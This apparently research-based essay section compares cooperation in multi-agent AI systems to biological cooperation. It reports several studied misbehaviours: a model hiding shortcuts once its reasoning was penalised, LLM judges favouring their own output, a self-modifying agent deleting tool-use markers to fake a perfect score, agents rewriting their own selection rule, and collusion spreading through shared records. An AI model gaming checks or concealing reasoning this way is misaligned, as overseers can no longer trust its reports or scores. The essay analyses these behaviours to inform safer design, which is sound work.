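An appointed enforcer still has to catch cheaters. In Seyedin and colleagues' game, an agent that withheld all 20 tokens saved 13.6, and the manager could take at most 30 tokens a round in fines. If the manager caught a lone free-rider every time, it could fine the agent more than it had saved. If it caught the agent only two times in five, the expected fine would be at most 12 tokens, and the agent would still come out ahead. Fines alone could not deter three free-riders at once, even if the manager caught them all, because it could take only 10 tokens from each.

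Penalties can also make cheating harder to see. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty on openly discussed shortcuts made the model mention them less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the written reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

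In a public goods game, the enforcer can look up how much each player contributed. The quality of a report or a piece of code is harder to measure, so developers often have a language model judge it, and that model may favour its own output. Zheng and colleagues compared models' verdicts with people's in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 per cent higher than people did, and an early Claude model gave its own answers a win rate about 25 per cent higher. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and the researchers considered their data too limited to prove a bias.

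Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported stronger evidence in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). GPT-4 could tell its own text from that of people and two other models 73.5 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own text better, the models also favoured it more. A model that recognises its own text can favour it when judging, unlike honeybee workers, which can't effectively tell full sisters from half-sisters. These are old models, so the effect sizes may not hold for current ones, but the risk is a good reason to hide authorship from the judges and to use judges from several developers.

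The enforcer also needs a reason to do its job. Seyedin and colleagues told their agents to maximise their own earnings, but every token a manager spent on sanctions came out of its own payoff, so a manager could earn more in the short run by punishing nobody. Designers can avoid this by not charging the enforcer for sanctions, and they can check its work by planting known cases of cheating and counting how many it reports.

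### One score for the whole team

Punishment takes away a cheater's gain afterwards, but developers can prevent the gain during training by giving every agent on a team the same score. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The greedy instance's habit of reserving computing time gained it 3 points but lowered the team's total by 6 points, so training on individual scores would make the habit more common, while training on the team's total would make it rarer.

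A team score works like fair meiosis, as long as the agents also have equal chances of being copied. An agent's behaviour then becomes more common only if the team does better, just as a gene under fair meiosis becomes more common only if the organism does better.

The counterpart fails if agents are penalized individually for their effort. Suppose a developer divides the team's score equally among ten agents but deducts points from each one for the text it writes. If an agent loses 1 point for work that earns the team 2, its share of the gain is only 0.2. This is the public goods game again, and training will teach the agents to do less.

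Agents may idle even when they aren't penalised for effort, because it is hard to tell from a team score what any one of them did. Suppose each agent's work varies in quality by the same amount, independently of the others'. The total for ten agents then has ten times the variance of one agent's work, so it takes about ten times as many trials to detect that one of them has improved. Sunehag and colleagues described another cause in *Value-Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017). Once one agent has learned to do the task, a partner that tries things out often gets in its way and lowers the score, so the partner learns to do nothing. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025), Zhang and colleagues found similar behaviour in language models. One agent was supposed to plan and the other to carry out the plan, but after training on a shared result,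 one of them did most of the work.

Methods of credit assignment try to work out how much each agent contributed. A simple one, the difference reward, gives an agent

(team's score) − (team's score if that agent had done nothing)

If the team scores 100 and would have scored 96 without an agent's work, that agent gets 4. An agent that idles gets zero. The luck of the other nine agents affects both scores, so it largely cancels out. An agent still can't gain by harming its teammates, because its actions don't change the score the team would have had without it. For instance, reserving the computing time would lower its reward by 6.

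The drawback is that somebody has to rerun the task without the agent or estimate what would have happened. The method can also undervalue backups. If two agents find the same error, removing either one changes nothing, so neither gets credit.

Motwani, Smith and colleagues used a related method in *MALT* (2024). They trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one to write an answer, one to criticise it and one to revise it. For each question, they sampled several outputs at every step, which produced a tree of attempts, and checked the final answers. They scored each output by the average result of the branches that followed it. A criticism therefore scored well if it tended to lead to correct revisions, even if the first answer was wrong.

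On a set of competition mathematics problems, the trained team answered about 16 per cent more questions correctly than the original model did alone. The gain was about 7 per cent on school mathematics and 9 per cent on common-sense questions. These gains combine the effects of dividing the work and of training, so they don't measure how much credit assignment added.

Ranking agents by individual credit can bring back the competition that a team score removes. Suppose an agent can take an action that lowers its own credit by 1 and a teammate's by 3. Training on the difference reward discourages this action. But if the developer keeps only the agent with the most credit, the same action could get the agent kept by putting it ahead of its teammate.

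## What deployed AI systems pass on to their successors

A selfish habit that an agent picks up during deployment affects later agents only if something carries it to them. Animals that set aside their germline early in development mostly lack such a route, since a mutation in a liver cell cannot get into an egg or sperm. The usual way of running language models creates a similar separation. A developer trains one set of weights, and thousands of instances then run on copies of it without changing it. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) calls language models "fundamentally static" for this reason. An instance keeps what it learns during a task in its working text, which disappears afterwards unless a person or a program saves it.

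### A barrier that people can move

In this comparison, the weights are the germline and the running instances are the soma. The separation is even stricter than in animals in one respect, because a computer copies a file of weights exactly, while stem cells in the testis mutate and compete with one another. Hintze points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) that a model that reproduced only by copying its weights could not evolve, because its copies would not vary.

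The main difference is that an AI system's barrier to inheritance is a policy. A developer can change it in a day by letting each new instance read the notes of earlier ones, whereas a roundworm cannot replace a lost germline. AI systems are therefore more like sponges, which do not set aside a germline early in development.

AI systems can also pass on what they have learned, which a germline mostly cannot. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* compares retraining AI models to Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring inherit what their parents acquired during life. Such inheritance can make adaptation much faster. In the model in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, selection without learning can only spread behaviour that some individuals already have, so adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour is rare at first. Inherited learning removes that delay. It could also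 speed the spread of a selfish habit wherever selection rewards it.

Gao and colleagues list the parts of an agent system that can change through experience: the model, its instructions and memory, its tools, and the connections between its components. They consider fully autonomous change a goal rather than current practice. But a successor can still inherit a habit if someone keeps the part that carries it.

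### Notes and standing instructions

The simplest way for a deployed AI system to pass something on is through text that a later instance reads. In the simulated market described earlier, instructions to answer briefly became dominant because new agents received altered copies of the most profitable agents' instructions. A record of past results can also change how later instances behave, even if nobody writes an instruction.

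*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with mathematics problems. An agent lost 0.7 units for using a coding tool or 0.2 for answering directly, and earned 1.2 for a correct answer to an easy problem or 5 for a hard one. The researchers gave the agents up to five rounds of easy problems, kept a record of their choices and rewards in the prompt, and then tested them on hard problems. Two versions of the model Qwen3-4B had first received extra training to use the tool.

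| Model | Tool use, before and after five rounds | Accuracy on hard problems, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on pairs of good and bad answers | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with rewards for correct answers and tool use | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |

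On an easy problem that the agent can solve either way, using the tool wastes half a unit. On a hard problem, the tool is worth using if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. The agents apparently applied what they learned on the easy problems to the hard ones. Their weights never changed, so deleting the record should undo the drift, and giving the record to a new instance would pass the habit on.

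Han and colleagues describe this as a shift towards self-interested strategies, but the habit didn't serve the agents' interests on hard problems. By my calculation from the table, the agent in the last row earned about 2.5 units per hard problem before the easy rounds and 2.0 after.

 The experiment therefore shows that a stored record can carry a bad habit, but not that it favours cheaters.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

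In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents produce modified versions of themselves, passing on code instead of notes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an 80-round run in which the language model's weights stayed fixed. The agents changed the software around the model, for example by adding more precise editing tools and a step that picks the best of several attempts at a task. The share of problems they solved on SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks, rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

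These changes also worked when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model. The first agent then solved 19 per cent of the tasks, and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent. A developer who installs new weights but keeps the old agent's code can therefore retain improvements made with the old model.

A later system also lets agents rewrite the procedure that produces the next version. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*Hyperagents*, 2026) evolved such agents on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, then moved them to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The researchers separately transferred the part that does tasks and the part that modifies agents, and let the system produce new versions for 50 rounds.

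| What the researchers transferred | Median gain in the grading score (scale 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.00 |
| Only the part that does tasks | 0.10 |
| Only the part that modifies agents | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from an inherited method of making successors. Some agents had also built themselves a permanent memory without being asked. They recorded which versions had done best, what had gone wrong and what to try next, and later versions consulted these records. A developer who relies on instances forgetting what they learned must therefore stop them from writing their own memory.

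Both experiments ran in closed environments with human oversight, and neither tested whether agents could benefit themselves while harming a group. They show that self-modifying agents can pass on useful changes. It is still unknown whether selfish changes would spread the same way among agents that work together.

### Traits that pass through training data

Developers often train one model on text that another wrote. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that this can transmit traits the text never mentions. A "teacher" model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The version published in *Nature* in 2026, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports the same effect for broadly misaligned behaviour.

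One explanation is that the student and teacher started from the same weights. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers then moves its weights towards the teacher's, which can change its behaviour on other subjects. If so, the effect should be weaker between less similar models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) tested this with small open models, mostly variants of Pythia. They compared each student with control students that had learned from a teacher without the preference. The last column below includes only students that showed a stronger preference than every control.

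| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in the preferred animal's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

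Transfer therefore does not require shared starting weights, but it is usually far stronger within the same model. Exceptions included a 61-point rise between two models that differed in both respects. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), by contrast, number sequences passed no preference between larger OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

Researchers also disagree about how much the effect depends on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to low-rank fine-tuning, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. But Tang and colleagues also found it in one Pythia model when they trained all the weights.

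Close kinship among the cells of a body removes reasons for conflict, but close similarity between a teacher model and its student makes it easier for an unwanted trait to get past a filter. Using a teacher from another model family should reduce that risk, though it may introduce that family's own faults.

A trait has to be passed on more than once to matter in a long lineage. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed a preference for owls through ten generations. Each generation was a fresh copy of the same base model, trained only on numbers the previous generation had written. The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The share fell to 55.6 per cent in the next generation and 21.1 per cent in the tenth. The untrained base model never mentioned them in 300 answers.

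After the first step, the share fell by about a tenth per generation on average. A trait that nobody selects for may therefore fade, but slowly enough to affect many successors. These figures come from three lineages, two of which the researchers chose because their teachers produced many usable numbers. In another lineage, the teacher answered mostly in words, the filter removed nearly everything, and the trait was not passed on.

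The trait could also be present without showing in the models' answers. When the researchers removed the standard instructions they had used in training, the tenth generation never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but its internal activity still showed a shift in the direction of the original teachers. A developer who tested the models only without those instructions would have concluded that the trait was gone, and selection based on those tests could not have removed it.

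Most of this evidence concerns harmless preferences in fairly small models. Cloud and colleagues regard the simplicity of the traits as a limitation, according to Nature Asia. But in October 2026, Anthropic researchers reported that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### AI systems that help build the next model

A model can also influence its successor by helping to build it. As Hintze notes, language models already write code and training data that developers use to train and run language models.

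A model passes on a trait only if its work makes its successor more like it, for instance through the training examples it chooses or the tests it designs. Writing the successor's code is not enough by itself, because most code would work the same way whoever wrote it.

This could happen without any plan. The experiments on AI judges found that some models favour text they recognise as their own. If such a model helped to select training data, the next model might learn more of its style and habits than the developer intended. To check whether this happens, a developer could have different models select the data and compare the resulting successors.

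### Spread from agent to agent

Text can also pass between agents when neither is the other's successor. Plasmids spread this way between bacteria, as the cheating nuclei did between fungal colonies that fused. Such transfer weakens the usual check on harmful variants, because a variant's spread no longer depends entirely on the success of its current host.

Suppose a piece of text makes agents worse at their jobs, so that only 70 of every 100 agents that store it have a successor that inherits their notes, while 100 ordinary agents have 100 successors. If the 100 carriers also pass the text to 40 unrelated agents whose successors keep it, the next generation will have 110 carriers. The text spreads although it harms every agent that stores it. In general, such a text spreads if the new carriers it gains through unrelated agents outnumber the successors that its current carriers lose by storing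 it.

Han and colleagues observed behaviour spreading through a shared record in a game with eight agents. Each agent started with one unit of capital and decided whether to join a collusive scheme. If enough agents joined, each member's capital grew by 20 per cent. Otherwise, each member lost 20 per cent. Agents that stayed out kept what they had. Joining therefore raised an agent's expected capital only if the scheme was more likely to succeed than fail.

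All the agents saw what the others had done. When the scheme needed two or four members, early successes encouraged more agents to join over the three rounds, even when the agents had been trained against collusion. In one run, membership rose from five to seven to all eight. When the scheme needed six or eight members, early failures discouraged agents, and membership often fell almost to zero. The behaviour spread by imitation, without any change to the weights. Members took nothing from the agents who stayed out, so this was not cheating within the group. In a real market, the losses would fall on customers or rivals.

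Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, offers evidence from outside the laboratory. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that posts urging other agents to do something were common. Potentially risky instructions were more likely than others to attract replies that enforced a norm. The study documents the spread of text, but it did not establish whether any agent carried out the instructions.

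*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) suggests that behaviour spread very little among agents on Moltbook. It found that they hardly responded to feedback or adapted to those they dealt with. An agent's writing seemed to depend on its underlying model or initial instructions, and no agent gained lasting influence. This also makes it doubtful that the disapproving replies worked as policing, because a reply that its target ignores does not reduce what the target might gain.

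Some of the posts may not reflect what agents do by themselves. *Form Without Function* (2026), another study of Moltbook, cites a security report whose title describes it as a network "any human can control". Overall, these studies offer little evidence that habits were already passing freely between agents on Moltbook. Agents that store what they read and act on it later could behave differently.

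### Who decides which variant gets copied

Whether AI has a counterpart to fair meiosis depends on who decides which agent gets copied, and on whether the agent can influence that decision other than by doing its job better.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed program that the agents cannot edit chooses which of them become parents. It favours agents with high scores and few existing offspring, but gives every agent in the archive some chance. The odds are deliberately unequal, unlike in fair meiosis, but in both cases the candidates do not control the selection, which is the feature that matters for conflict.

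They can still influence the score. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran a version of the system meant to stop agents from pretending to have used a tool. The checker looked for markers that the software recorded whenever an agent really used a tool. After only two modifications to its lineage, one agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 by removing the markers, without solving the problem. The best agent that the researchers describe as making honest progress scored 1.67.

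Gaming a selection score resembles meiotic drive. The *t* haplotype of house mice gets into more offspring without making the mice better. Similarly, the agent without markers improved its chance of having descendants without being a better agent. If that chance were exactly proportional to the score, and both agents had the same number of offspring, the system would choose the agent without markers 1.2 times as often as the honest one.

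Other genes can evolve to suppress a meiotic driver, but in the Darwin Gödel Machine the other agents could not expose the false score, so the researchers had to find it themselves. The false score arose even though they had hidden the checking code from the agents, a step they report made gaming less frequent.

Choosing parents at random would be closer to fair meiosis, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tried it in a side experiment with hyperagents. They compared random choice with a rule that the agents could rewrite and with the researchers' own rule, which was based on scores and numbers of offspring. The first agent scored 0.030 on average across two kinds of task.

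| How the system chose parents | Score of the best agent on test tasks |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.428 |
| At random to begin with, but agents could rewrite the rule | 0.491 |
| By the researchers' fixed rule | 0.532 |

Choosing parents by lottery achieved about four-fifths of the improvement that the researchers' rule did. With only five runs of each version, none of the differences was statistically significant, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. The lottery applied only to the choice of parents, so an agent that gamed the final evaluation could still have come out as the best.

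When agents could rewrite the rule for choosing parents, they soon replaced the lottery with formulas that favoured high scores and parents with few offspring. The published formula treats all agents alike, including descendants of the agent that wrote it. But these agents could rewrite the rules of their own selection, which a gene under fair meiosis cannot do. In the main experiments, the researchers kept the method of choosing parents and the evaluation fixed, partly for safety. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) likewise describes the evaluator as off limits to the agents, though they can revise much of the procedure that produces new versions.

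People make the final choice among candidate models for most deployments, but they rely on test results, user ratings and, increasingly, work by other models. A developer can keep the choice independent of the candidates by having people or unrelated models run the evaluation, storing its code and records where the candidates cannot change them, and testing under conditions the candidates did not encounter in training.
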